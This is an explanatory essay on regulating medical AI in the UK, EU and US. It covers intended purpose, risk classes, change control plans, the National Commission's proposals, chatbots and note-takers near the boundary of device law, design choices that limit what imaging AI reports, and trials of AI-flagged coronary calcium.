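The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a British manufacturer's statement of intended purpose also covers who will use the device and how its outputs should influence their decisions.

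A product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device. The EU's definition includes predicting disease as well as diagnosing and treating it, so a five-year diabetes forecast sold for patient care is a device. Forecasts from the same model that are sold only for planning hospital budgets would probably fall outside the definition.

The intended purpose also determines a device's risk class. The EU has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a government, must assess the product before sale. An AI product that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under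 the AI Act, so a few words in its purpose statement can add legal duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes and puts most imaging software in the middle one, class II. Makers of class II devices usually apply for clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two products must have the same intended use, so a product with an entirely new purpose needs another route to market.

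Finally, the intended purpose limits what the maker may claim. EU law forbids makers to suggest uses outside the purpose that was assessed, and an American company that promotes an uncleared use is breaking the law. These rules bind the seller much more than the doctor, who can generally still use a device for something else, which regulators call *off-label* use.

### Taking the stone detector to market

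Suppose a company wants to sell software that alerts radiologists to CT scans of adults that may show an obstructive kidney stone. The words "adults" and "obstructive" determine whose scans the company needs for testing and which stones count. "Alerts" means that a radiologist will still read every scan. In the United States, the company could apply under the class II category for triage software, which notifies clinicians of time-sensitive images. It would mostly have to show how often the alerts are right and how quickly they arrive. In the EU, it could argue for class IIa because the software only changes the order in which radiologists read the scans.

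The company would need different evidence if it replaced "alerts radiologists to" with "rules out". Aidoc's stone detection had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96.9%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 300 have a stone, the software would miss 18 stones and correctly clear 678 of the other 700 patients. About one all-clear in 39 would be wrong. When the software only sets the reading order, the 18 patients with missed stones wait their normal turn and a radiologist still looks at their scans. If the emergency department relies on the all-clear, those patients may go home with a blocked kidney. A notified body would have good grounds to insist on a higher class for the version that rules out stones, although its code could be identical.

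### Adding one finding

The company then learns that its underlying foundation model can also pick out liver tumours. It wants to add them to the product.

| Step | For liver tumours | For stones |
|---|---|---|
| Define the finding | Decide which tumours count, and from what size | No change |
| Collect scans and expert readings | Start again, with and without tumours | Keep the existing set |
| Set the alarm threshold and test accuracy | Start again | Repeat if the company has retrained the shared model |
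| Assess possible harm | Consider needless biopsies and false reassurance | Check whether the extra alarms delay urgent scans |
| Write the purpose and instructions | Add the finding | Check that the old wording still holds |
| Go back to the regulator | Submit the new use for review | Include any new stone results |

In the United States, a major change to the intended use requires a new submission. In the EU, the company must tell its notified body about a substantial change, and the body decides what it needs to assess again. The FDA might also doubt that liver tumours belong in software for time-sensitive images, because a patient with a tumour can usually wait days, while one with an obstructive stone may need treatment within hours. If the company claimed that the software helped radiologists detect tumours, it would probably have to show that they found more tumours with the software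 than without it.

Testing also needs a certain number of patients. If the true sensitivity is about 90% and the company wants to know it to within five percentage points, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 140 scans that show a tumour.

If one scan in 100 shows the condition, the company has to search about 14,000 scans to find 140 cases. If one in 1,000 does, it has to search about 140,000. Archives make searches this large possible, but only if someone can describe the condition to the people searching.

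A small loss of sensitivity to stones is also hard to confirm by retesting. In a test with 150 stones, a fall from 94% to 91% means the software missed four more, which could easily happen by chance if the company used a new set of scans. Running both versions on the same scans would show exactly which stones the old version found and the new one missed, but the company would still need a larger test to establish that a small loss wasn't due to chance.

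### Closed lists built on open training

The FDA followed this pattern in January 2026 when it cleared Aidoc's foundation-model product for a closed list of eleven findings. It did the same in a2z Radiology's clearances. Foundation models had made new findings cheaper to develop, but each finding still needed its own definition and evidence. The FDA had to judge only the outputs that the companies wanted to sell, not everything the underlying models might be able to detect.

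In 2013 the FDA told the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop marketing a service that reported on 254 diseases and conditions, because the company had not shown that the reports were accurate enough for medical use. The FDA later authorised narrower 23andMe products, starting with a carrier test for one rare disease in 2015, followed by risk reports for ten conditions in 2017 and a report on three BRCA variants in 2018. Customers lost access to many results for years, including some that might have helped them. But for the results that came back, someone had checked the laboratory's accuracy and whether ordinary people understood the report.

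This approach requires more test data as the list grows. Merlin's developers tested it on 692 groups of diagnosis codes. Testing sensitivity on 140 positive scans for each group would require nearly 97,000 positive results, although one scan could count towards several groups. Merlin's whole training set had only 15,331 scans. To sell such a model, a maker would have to leave most of its abilities off the list or persuade regulators to accept much weaker evidence.

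### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI products want to improve them often, and requiring a full submission for every improvement would discourage them from fixing known faults. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. The MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* describes this as a maker's plan that specifies certain modifications to a device and the methods for carrying them out. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe each change, set out a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker needs no further submission to release a change that passes the agreed tests.

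The stone company could plan to retrain its detector for a new make of scanner. It would specify in the plan where the new scans will come from, how radiologists will label them and what accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version missed that target, the company could not release it under the plan. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider specified at the first assessment.

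The plan can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, because the maker has nothing to describe and the FDA has no test to approve. The company might already know that it wants the device to detect liver tumours next year, but the FDA recommends that planned changes keep a device within its original intended use, and this one would not.

A company could try to get around this by describing a method instead of a change. Its plan might allow any new finding that reaches 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 140 positive scans. That standard could be reasonable for a common condition, but for one that affects 1 patient in 1,000, only about one alarm in 56 would be true. The company could require higher specificity for rarer conditions, but it would still have to know how a false alarm affects the patient. A radiologist can dismiss some alarms in seconds, while others lead to a biopsy. Each condition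 would therefore need its own assessment of harm, and providing that is much of the purpose of a new submission.

Change control also depends on the maker changing something. Suppose researchers discover that the existing stone detector's internal values predict diabetes. The company has not altered the software, so there is no modification for a plan to cover. Selling the forecast would be a new use, but a hospital with access to those internal values might try the forecast before the company had decided whether to sell it.

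A product built on someone else's language model can behave differently after the supplier updates the model, even if the product's maker has changed nothing. Participants in the MHRA workshop, which looked only at products based on large language models, therefore wanted makers to keep monitoring how the model, its instructions and the clinical outcomes affect one another. A change control plan can require this monitoring but can't specify in advance what the maker will find.

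### The National Commission's proposals

The UK has been considering how far approval should depend on a single assessment. In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, and deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, wrote in the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that any technology "has to prove its worth".

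The Commission's main criticism was that current rules suit products that stay the same. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article in the health technology news outlet HTN, quotes the Commission's view that AI products may change rapidly, perform differently in different settings and depend on the people and data around them. An assessment before sale can establish how a stone detector performed on particular scans in a particular year. But a hospital with different scanners, or with radiologists who have begun to rely on the software, may get different results.

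The Commission recommended *staged authorisation*, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new product would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions while its maker collected evidence for fuller authorisation. According to HTN, the early sites would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready to manage AI. The Commission expected that checking every change to an adaptive product before sale would be impractical, so it also wanted the MHRA to create a way to authorise changes in advance. Monitoring would continue throughout a product's working life.

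For the stone detector, this clearly improves on a single test. One hospital could run it while radiologists read every scan as usual, count the missed stones and false alarms, and give the results to the MHRA before other hospitals bought it. But a hospital that is ready for AI is likely to have more staff and better computers than others, so the detector might not do as well elsewhere. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

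Staged authorisation would help less with software that reports anything abnormal, because there is no predefined test for the software to pass, as there is for a learner driver. The hospital could supervise the software for a year and see that its most common findings were usually right, but it would have little evidence about the rare ones. The MHRA could then authorise only the well-tested findings, which would limit the product to a fixed list.

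Under British rules, the makers of many AI products declare them to be in class I, the lowest risk class, and register them without an independent assessment. HTN reports that the Commission thought this left the risks and benefits for patients poorly understood, and that some of these products might need more oversight before use. The Commission also recommended fines for makers that break the rules and contracts that divide responsibilities between the maker and the hospital.

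On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The response gives initial priorities and next steps but does not change the law, so makers still have to follow the existing regulations. The MHRA opened a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulatory methods with real products. This phase will concentrate on monitoring products after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The previous phase, described in the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), worked with seven technologies from 51 applicants and examined change control plans and how to manage the intended purpose of generative AI.

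The Commission discussed AI without a narrow purpose. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* of its December 2025 meeting record that members considered a paper on future systems able to match health professionals "in many domains" and agreed that regulation should start preparing for them. They also discussed oversight of AI sold directly to the public. The resulting recommendations, as announced by the MHRA and summarised by HTN, include a clearer definition of a medical device and better ways to classify products, but no separate route for products without a narrow purpose. Most of the recommendations address products that change over time, but a chatbot that answers any medical question would be difficult to assess even if it were never updated.

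### General-purpose models and health questions

Patients already ask general-purpose chatbots medical questions. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, cite studies in which chatbots' answers about abortion, perinatal depression and recovery from surgery varied in completeness and consistency. Answers can also change when someone rewords the question or the company updates the model, which makes errors hard to reproduce.

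Neither American nor EU law makes a general-purpose model a medical device simply because people use it for medical purposes. In the United States, whether software is a device depends on its intended use, with some exemptions that Congress created in 2016. One covers software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle. Another covers certain decision support for clinicians, provided they can review the reasons for a recommendation and don't have to rely on the software. The FDA relaxed its guidance in both areas in January 2026. The decision-support exemption still excludes advice to patients and software that analyses medical images, such as the stone detector. A chatbot marketed to patients for diagnosing flank pain would be a device, but a company that marketed a general assistant, which patients then asked about flank pain, would have a good argument that its product was not.

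The EU regulates general-purpose models separately under the AI Act, which defines them as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since August 2025, companies releasing new ones have had to document them and publish a summary of the training content. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties apply whatever the model is for, but they don't include showing how accurately it assesses, for example, a spot on the liver. Device law requires that evidence only once someone gives the model a medical purpose.

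Often one company builds a general model and another gives it a medical purpose. If a start-up builds a symptom checker on a general model and sells it to patients, the start-up is the device's maker. The AI Act also puts a provider's duties on anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk. Holding the start-up responsible is sensible because it chose the medical use, but it may know little about how the model was trained and may have no control over updates.

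As passed in 2024, the AI Act would have applied its high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but Santangelo and colleagues give the date as August 2028. Makers of medical AI therefore have an extra year to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as training data and logs. They are still regulated in the meantime, because the Medical Device Regulation and data protection law already apply. The delay matters least for a chatbot whose maker gives it no medical purpose, since the high-risk duties for devices would not have applied to it anyway.

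### A chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use

Numan, a British digital healthcare provider, offers Nu, a health coach based on a large language model. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool, outside device law, but planned to let it explain users' own blood test results. In February 2026, participants in the AI Airlock workshop discussed whether this would make Nu a medical device. They came from companies, the NHS, regulators, universities and patient groups, and the MHRA published their views without adopting them as policy.

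They thought Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data, or once Numan claimed Nu could manage or diagnose a condition. They also found the line between wellness and medicine hard to draw. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily about lifestyle, but it might be medical when given to a patient taking an obesity drug. Nobody was sure whether telling a user they have low iron is a diagnosis, as telling them they are anaemic would be.

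They were much firmer about disclaimers. In their view, saying that a chatbot is no substitute for a doctor was not enough if the product gave people definite medical conclusions. The product should be judged by what it does and the risks it creates. They were less strict about hedged wording and did not regard "You may have this disease" as medical advice.

That distinction is too generous to makers. A patient who reads that they may have cancer will often do the same things as one who reads that they have it, and a company could add "may" to every answer without making any safer. The distinction also fits poorly with the same document's explanation of existing rules, where the MHRA notes that, for products used by the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis, which affects the risk class.

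A day after the scan, the kidney stone patient might paste the radiology report, which mentions a small liver lesion, into a chatbot whose terms of use exclude medical advice. The chatbot could give a dictionary definition of "lesion". It could also tell the patient that this one is almost certainly a cyst and that the follow-up scan is unnecessary. The second answer interprets one person's results and could delay a cancer diagnosis. If the company advertises that users can upload their test results and understand them, that advertising counts as evidence of the chatbot's intended purpose in both Europe and America, despite the terms of use. A company that never mentions health in its advertising is much harder to regulate.

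Workshop participants pointed out that strict rules for chatbots with a declared medical purpose may also drive users to general models that answer freely. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. This would remove the unfair advantage, but also a lot of harmless and useful information. To follow the recommendation, a company would need to separate medical advice from everything else, which the participants had been unable to do in the example of 10,000 steps.

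### A note-taker that begins to suggest diagnoses

Some software transcribes consultations and drafts the clinical notes. The MHRA's 2026 guidance on this technology, as quoted by HTN, leaves a product outside device law for now if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise consultations, write letters, or propose clinical codes that a clinician then checks. The guidance still recommends that users consider how to deploy these products safely.

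The exclusion makes sense for a faithful record of what the doctor and patient said, but it is more doubtful for clinical codes. If the doctor says "kidney stone", choosing the matching code is clerical work. When the doctor has only described flank pain and blood in the urine, suggesting the code for kidney stones amounts to suggesting a diagnosis. The clinician reviews the code in both cases, but in the second the software proposed the diagnosis.

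The maker of TORTUS, a British product of this kind, had declared it a class I medical device. The maker's central question at the workshop was when the product would move from supporting documentation to supporting diagnosis, which would probably put it in a higher class. If an update added a box to the draft note for a patient with flank pain, listing a stone, appendicitis and an aortic aneurysm as possible causes, the software would be contributing to the diagnosis. The MHRA document's description of direct diagnosis includes claims to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks, so a maker that advertised the box would find it hard to stay in class I.

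The maker would then need a different kind of evidence. It can validate a transcript by comparing it with a recording, but to validate the list of causes, it has to find out what was wrong with each patient and whether doctors who saw the list did better than those who didn't. It would also have to decide which conditions the software may suggest, because if the software can name any disease, there is no finite list to test.

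A new version of the underlying language model might start adding "consider aneurysm" to its summaries without the maker intending it, because the notes it learned from contained such remarks. The maker's stated purpose would not change. The MHRA document acknowledges that a maker's intention doesn't always determine what a language model produces, especially without technical safeguards. The maker should notice the change and either stop it or seek approval for it, but until then the product would be suggesting diagnoses, a function nobody had assessed.

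Software that only summarises consultations can still affect a diagnosis. If a patient mentions that their father died of a ruptured aneurysm and the software leaves it out, the next doctor may not think of the aorta. Workshop participants made a similar point about allergies, where a small omission can do far more damage than a misspelt address. They also worried that doctors would check the notes less as the software became more accurate. If one note in 1,000 had a serious omission, a service handling 50,000 consultations a day would produce 50 such notes daily. A rule based on intended purpose puts this software outside device law because its maker intends it only to summarise, although an omission could harm a patient as badly as a wrong suggestion.

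### Who chooses the words

Makers write the purpose statement, and they gain from writing one that attracts less regulation. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a system for recording the brain's electrical activity. Its maker, BioSemi, said it was not for medical use, but a competitor, Brain Products, argued that it still needed certification as a medical device. The court held that equipment for investigating the body's processes is a medical device only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose. The ruling protected companies that make research equipment and sports products from rules meant for hospitals.

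Defenders of the current approach are partly right that regulators can look beyond a product's stated purpose to how people will foreseeably use it. European makers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they assess a device's risks, and the AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems. If the stone company can foresee that tired doctors will treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, it has to deal with that risk even though its instructions forbid the practice.

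But those duties apply only once a product is a medical device or a high-risk system, and they don't by themselves turn a general chatbot into one. A maker that successfully keeps medicine out of a product's stated purpose can avoid the risk assessment that would have required it to consider medical misuse. The reply therefore works for the stone detector, where misuse is a matter of degree, but largely fails for the chatbot.

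American regulators can use more evidence of intended use, including a device's design and the circumstances of its sale. If a company trains a chatbot on clinical cases, lets users connect their health records and sells it through pharmacies, the FDA could argue that these facts outweigh a disclaimer. Under FDA rules since 2021, however, a company's knowledge that doctors use a device off-label is not enough by itself to prove that the company intended that use.

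Foreseeable use would also be a poor test on its own. People foreseeably use search engines and encyclopedias to work out what is wrong with them, and nobody wants those assessed as diagnostic devices. A workable test would need signs that the maker had built or sold the product for medical decisions about individuals, such as a connection to health records or a feature that interprets blood tests. The name could be another sign, since workshop participants thought that calling a non-medical tool a "Clinical Companion" could imply a medical purpose. The American definition is already close to such a test. European regulators have to rely more on finding contradictions between a maker's disclaimer and its advertising.

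Product liability law may cover some of what device classification misses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts applying it must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether the product was defective, so a company that knows patients paste radiology reports into its chatbot can't count on a disclaimer to protect it. A patient would still have to show that the chatbot's answer caused the harm, and could sue only after being harmed, for example after a missed tumour had grown.

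Regulators would also need to know how people use these products. In its call for evidence, set out in the MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare information and questions*, the Commission asked whether AI products are used according to their intended purpose. Makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Makers of products that have stayed outside device law have no such duty under the British regulations, so the MHRA may get the least information about the products whose purpose is most in dispute. Workshop participants suggested that doctors and the health service could act as "smoke detectors" for misuse. But a doctor can report a chatbot's bad advice only if the patient comes in and mentions it, and the patient who believed that the liver lesion was a cyst may not come in.

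## Designing systems to limit what they look for and report

Regulators often learn about an unwanted finding only after someone has acted on it, if they learn about it at all, but designers can step in earlier. On the kidney stone scan, they could keep everyone from looking at the liver, or let software examine the liver but withhold most of its findings. They could also pick one condition, test the software on it, and then look for it deliberately.

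### Hiding the organs nobody asked about

Kwee and colleagues argued in the *British Journal of Radiology* in 2023 for hiding organs that have no bearing on the doctor's question. In their proposal, a segmentation model, which labels each point in a scan with the organ it belongs to, identifies these organs, and software blacks them out before a radiologist opens the scan. The hospital archives the complete images where nobody will see them by accident. In the kidney stone example, the software hides the liver, gallbladder, pancreas, spleen and bones. In another example, for blood in the urine, it shows only the kidneys, ureters and bladder. This second version would hide an aortic aneurysm that the first would leave in view.

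Kwee and colleagues compare limiting what an AI system looks for with ordering blood tests. A laboratory could measure dozens of things in one tube of blood, but doctors order only the tests they need, partly because each extra test can raise a false alarm. The laboratory keeps the tube for a while in case the doctor needs another test. Hospitals could charge for each organ the system examines, as laboratories charge for each test, so that doctors would think harder about which ones to request.

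The comparison with an unrun laboratory test is weaker once the scan is archived, because the unrun test leaves no result, while the blacked-out tumour is still in the stored image. The proposal bars people from viewing the archive, but a hospital that ran an abnormality detector on it would undo the blackout, so the archive would need to be closed to software as well.

The same group tested the blackout on scans of 27 patients with suspected stones (Kwee, Roest and colleagues, 2023, *A new medical imaging postprocessing and interpretation concept*). The patients had 32 incidental findings in the organs on the software's list, and the software completely concealed 28 of them. The urinary tract stayed fully visible in 26 patients. In the other, the software misclassified calcium in a blood vessel as bone and obscured less than a centimetre of ureter, enough to hide a small stone.

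In *Focused View CT Urography*, Sluijter, Roest and colleagues (2025) tested software that shows only the urinary tract on scans of 39 patients with blood in their urine. The software displayed the whole tract in 26 of them. In those 26, one radiologist found all 13 abnormalities and raised one false alarm. A second radiologist, who had no experience with such images, missed five of the 19 likely causes of bleeding in the full group. This radiologist also noticed a widened artery in the pelvis, which may have been visible because the software leaves a 10 mm margin around the urinary tract.

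Results for stroke were similar. In *Focused view CT angiography for selective visualization of stroke related arteries*, Roest, Kloet and colleagues (2023) removed the background completely in all 41 test patients, but the images of several artery segments close to bone were barely good enough for diagnosis, or worse. In these small studies, the software was better at hiding unwanted organs than at keeping the others intact.

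Kwee and colleagues would not use the blackout on every scan. When a doctor suspects appendicitis or diverticulitis, many other abdominal diseases and even pneumonia could explain the symptoms, so they would remove only the bones and leave the organs that might be involved in view. If a radiologist found a tumour in the urinary tract, the hospital would retrieve the full scan to see whether the tumour had spread.

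This exemption arguably covers their own example of flank pain, which also has many causes. It might be safer to show the urinary tract first, and the rest of the scan only if no stone explained the pain. The blackout also depends on the doctor asking the right question. Kwee and colleagues cite evidence that most imaging requests are inadequate, and they hope that having to choose organs would improve them. Until it did, the software would be hiding organs based on poor requests.

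### The cancer behind the blackout

Hiding the liver could leave a curable cancer undetected, but Kwee and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that searching for such cancers does patients more good than harm. They see no basic difference between a radiologist's search through organs nobody asked about and whole-body scans of people without symptoms, which no professional body endorses. They compared the radiologist's search with ten classic criteria for a screening programme and found that it clearly met none of them. They add that some cancers are harmless, citing autopsy studies in which the great majority of unsuspected kidney cancers had not spread to distant organs.

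A lack of evidence that the search helps doesn't show that hiding organs is safe, though it is fair to ask for that evidence. Studies of unsuspected cancers make the disease look milder than it is because they leave out people whose cancers had already made them ill enough to get a diagnosis. A stone scan also has to show the kidneys, so evidence about kidney cancer is little help in judging what a radiologist would miss if the pancreas were hidden.

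Kwee and colleagues want a randomised trial to settle the question. Half of the patients would have an ordinary scan and half a modified one, and researchers would compare the two groups' length and quality of life over many years. The blackout makes such a trial easier to run, because no patient has to agree to leave a known lesion alone. But if 5% of patients died during the study after an ordinary reading and 5.2% after a modified one, researchers would need about 190,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

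For now, a radiologist who used the blackout could face a malpractice suit, because current standards require evaluating the entire image. Kwee and colleagues suggest letting well-informed patients choose between a full reading and one with the blackout. That would suit the minority who don't want to hear about unrelated findings.

### Choosing what the software may report

A *closed output list* lets software process the whole scan but name only certain conditions. *A Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Abdominal Imaging*, from 2023, gives examples of incidental findings that commercial products could then detect on abdominal scans, including blood clots at the lung bases, free air in the abdomen, collapsed vertebrae and tears in the aorta. Most of these can be emergencies, so a doctor would want to know about them whatever the scan was for. The FDA has since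 cleared longer lists, but these still limit which conditions the software can report.

Designers can also set a threshold based on what a doctor would do about the finding. Dayraki and colleagues classed findings as major if they needed tests or treatment during the hospital visit or soon afterwards, moderate if they needed outpatient follow-up, and minor if they needed nothing. Software that left out minor findings would have reported something for 564 patients instead of 1,531, and software limited to major findings would have done so for 93.

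Experts don't always agree on which findings need follow-up. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* examined 229 people without symptoms. For the types of finding that American College of Radiology guidelines cover, the guidelines recommended follow-up in 9 cases and the radiologists' reports recommended it in 14. Software that followed the guidelines would have sent about a third fewer people for more tests, but the comparison doesn't show whether any of the extra tests would have been useful.

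The basic calculation is short. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, B the benefit of acting on a true alarm and H the harm of acting on a false one. Reporting does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

For a rare condition where only one alarm in 12 is true, the benefit has to be more than 11 times the harm. An alarm for an aortic aneurysm could easily meet that test, because an ultrasound scan can check it at little risk and surgery can prevent a fatal rupture. An alarm for a slow-growing tumour that only a biopsy can confirm might not meet it. With an untreatable disease, B is mostly the value of knowing, which differs between patients, so a designer can't set one threshold for everyone. And p is unknown for a forecast that hasn't been validated.

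### Masking genes before the analysis

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in prenatal and pediatric genomic medicine* (Coghlan, Gyngell and Vears, 2023) discusses sequencing a fetus's genome after an ultrasound scan has shown an abnormality. Before the analysis, genetics laboratories can mask chosen genes so that the software never examines them. When they sequence a child's genome, for instance, they can mask the BRCA genes and let the child decide as an adult whether to learn about their cancer risk.

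If the laboratory has the parents' DNA too, it can restrict the analysis to variants that are new in the fetus or that cause disease only when a child inherits a copy from each parent. A BRCA variant from one parent fits neither description, so this filter would hide it, and the parent who carries it would miss a warning about their own health.

Coghlan and colleagues argue that designers need to build limits on what AI looks for and reports into the system from the start. With an opaque neural network, it may be impossible to tell how the software selected the genes to include or the results to return, and parents can't give properly informed consent to a selection nobody can explain. They also say the software must not override parents who decline incidental findings. They warn that parents might end a pregnancy because of a variant that raises the risk of breast cancer in adulthood, although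 most people with such a variant might never develop a tumour or might develop one too late in life to benefit from treatment.

Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge that filters don't suit parents who want every result. A laboratory could let each family choose its filters, because the masked genes have names and someone can explain what they do. A hospital could offer patients a similar choice for listed conditions on a stone scan, but it could not mask an abnormality that nobody has named.

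### Removing a trait from a model

Masking part of an image or limiting what a model reports does not guarantee that the model no longer encodes information about a trait it never reports. When Sutariya and Petersen masked most of the area outside the lungs in each chest X-ray, their add-on for predicting race kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Developers can try to remove the trait from the model's internal values instead. In *adversarial training*, they train a second network to predict the trait from those values, and penalise the main model when the second network succeeds. Elazar and Goldberg tried this with written text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). By the end of training, the second network did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same internal values could still predict the writers' traits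 well above chance. A developer who relied on the first test would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

Another method removes a direction from the model's internal values. Let h be the list of values for one scan, and let w be a direction of length 1 along which smokers and non-smokers differ on average. The developer replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

This can make the two groups' average values equal, which leaves little for a classifier to use if it only adds up weighted values. A more flexible classifier may still tell the groups apart. Suppose one internal value is 0 for every non-smoker, +1 for half of the smokers and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, and the value itself has an AUC of 0.5 for smoking, but its distance from 0 has an AUC of 1.

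Removing a trait can also make a model less accurate, because traits such as age and smoking help predict disease. More basically, developers have to know which trait to remove and have examples labelled with it. Few would have thought of removing race from X-ray models when radiologists believed that the images didn't reveal it. Trait removal can reduce a known risk, provided someone keeps checking whether new classifiers can still detect the trait, but it offers little protection against traits nobody has thought of.

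### When a hospital already has the result

Suppose software measures the aorta on the stone scan, finds a 7 cm aneurysm, and suppresses the result because aneurysms aren't on its list. If the aneurysm later ruptures, the hospital will have to explain why it had the measurement and told nobody. The hospital would be in a better position if the software had never measured the aorta, although the family could still argue that a radiologist should have looked.

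A suppressed result doesn't always create a duty to disclose it. As with any unrequested finding, the duty depends largely on how reliable and useful the result is and on what the patient wants. An untested score for future diabetes that no person has read creates a weak duty at most. The aneurysm creates a strong one because the measurement is easy to check and the patient could die without treatment.

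The simplest way to avoid unrequested findings is to limit what is analyzed in the first place, as laboratories do when they mask genes to exclude them from analysis. A hospital that uses a general model may not have that option, since the model could produce many results at once. The hospital could instead always send a short list of urgent, well-tested findings to a doctor and delete the rest under a rule set in advance. If it stored the other findings, it would have to reconsider them whenever new evidence or a new treatment made one worth acting on.

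### Looking deliberately for calcium in the heart's arteries

Among the targets of opportunistic screening, coronary artery calcium has the most trial evidence. These hardened deposits indicate disease in the arteries that supply the heart. Patel and Williams (2026), in *Coronary artery calcium score*, cite pooled studies that found them on 52% of chest CT scans and linked them to about twice the risk of death. The cardiologist Ron Blankstein told Hall (2026), in *SCCT*, that radiologists can see the deposits but often ignore them.

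Calcium is a favourable case because it is common, which keeps the share of false alarms down, and because doctors usually respond with a statin, a cheap drug that lowers cholesterol, rather than a biopsy.

A team at Stanford tested the approach in a randomised trial called NOTIFY-1, published in 2023. The team ran a deep learning program over chest scans from 2014 to 2019 that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The program flagged calcium in 424 of 2,113 patients who had no known artery disease and no previous statin prescription. After further exclusions, a radiologist checked 194 of the flagged patients and confirmed calcium in 173 (89%).

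The team then randomly assigned 86 patients to notification and 87 to usual care. It sent each patient in the notification group and their primary care doctor a picture of the calcium, along with the guideline advice on statins. Within six months, 44 of the notified patients (51.2%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 (6.9%) in usual care. Notification also led to more testing for heart disease, with 15.1% of notified patients tested, compared with 2.3% in usual care.

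A larger trial had similar results for treatment. *AI INFORM Trial* (Huck, Blair and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, with funding from the company that makes the software. The researchers notified only the clinicians, through an alert in the health record and an email. After a year, 62.7% of patients in the notification group had started or increased cholesterol treatment, compared with 19.1% in usual care. LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notification group and 4 mg/dL in usual care, which suggests that many patients were taking the drugs. This time, the two groups had about the same amount of further heart testing, possibly because patients received no message, though the trials also differed in other ways.

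### Prescriptions and health outcomes

These trials show that a well-defined AI finding can change what doctors prescribe, but not that patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks. Patel and Williams wrote in April 2026 that no randomised study of incidental calcium had yet published results on such outcomes, and AI INFORM, which reported in July, was too small to provide that evidence.

Several newer trials also concentrate on treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026) features PICTURE, which tested whether real-time notification led to more statin prescriptions. Patel and Williams expect PICTURE to report on cardiovascular events over ten years. However, it enrolled only 202 people, according to BiotechHunter's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*. If a tenth of them had an event in that time, each group would have about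 ten events, far too few to detect a moderate benefit. Tundra Space's *Notification of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium in Patients With Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes NOTIFY-ASCVD, a trial in people who already have artery disease. UCLA describes a multi-site trial that will measure cholesterol treatment and cholesterol levels.

One trial would have addressed the question directly. Its main outcome was the time until a patient died or had a heart attack or stroke, over six years. MedPath's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* gives a recruitment target of 40,000. But a February 2026 update on Syfrah (2023), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists the trial as withdrawn, the status registries use for studies that stop before enrolling anyone.

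| Trial | People | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NOTIFY-1 | 173 | Statin prescriptions |
| PICTURE | 202 | Statin prescriptions |
| NOTIFY-ASCVD | 233 | Starting cholesterol treatment |
| AI INFORM | 660 | Starting or increasing cholesterol treatment |
| NOTIFY, withdrawn | 40,000 planned | Death, heart attack or stroke |

A rough calculation shows why the withdrawn trial had to be so large. Earlier statin trials suggest that lowering LDL by 39 mg/dL prevents about 22% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In AI INFORM, notification lowered LDL by an extra 13 mg/dL, which would prevent about 8% of these events. If 10% of patients in usual care had an event during the study, 9.2% of notified patients would. Researchers would need about 21,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

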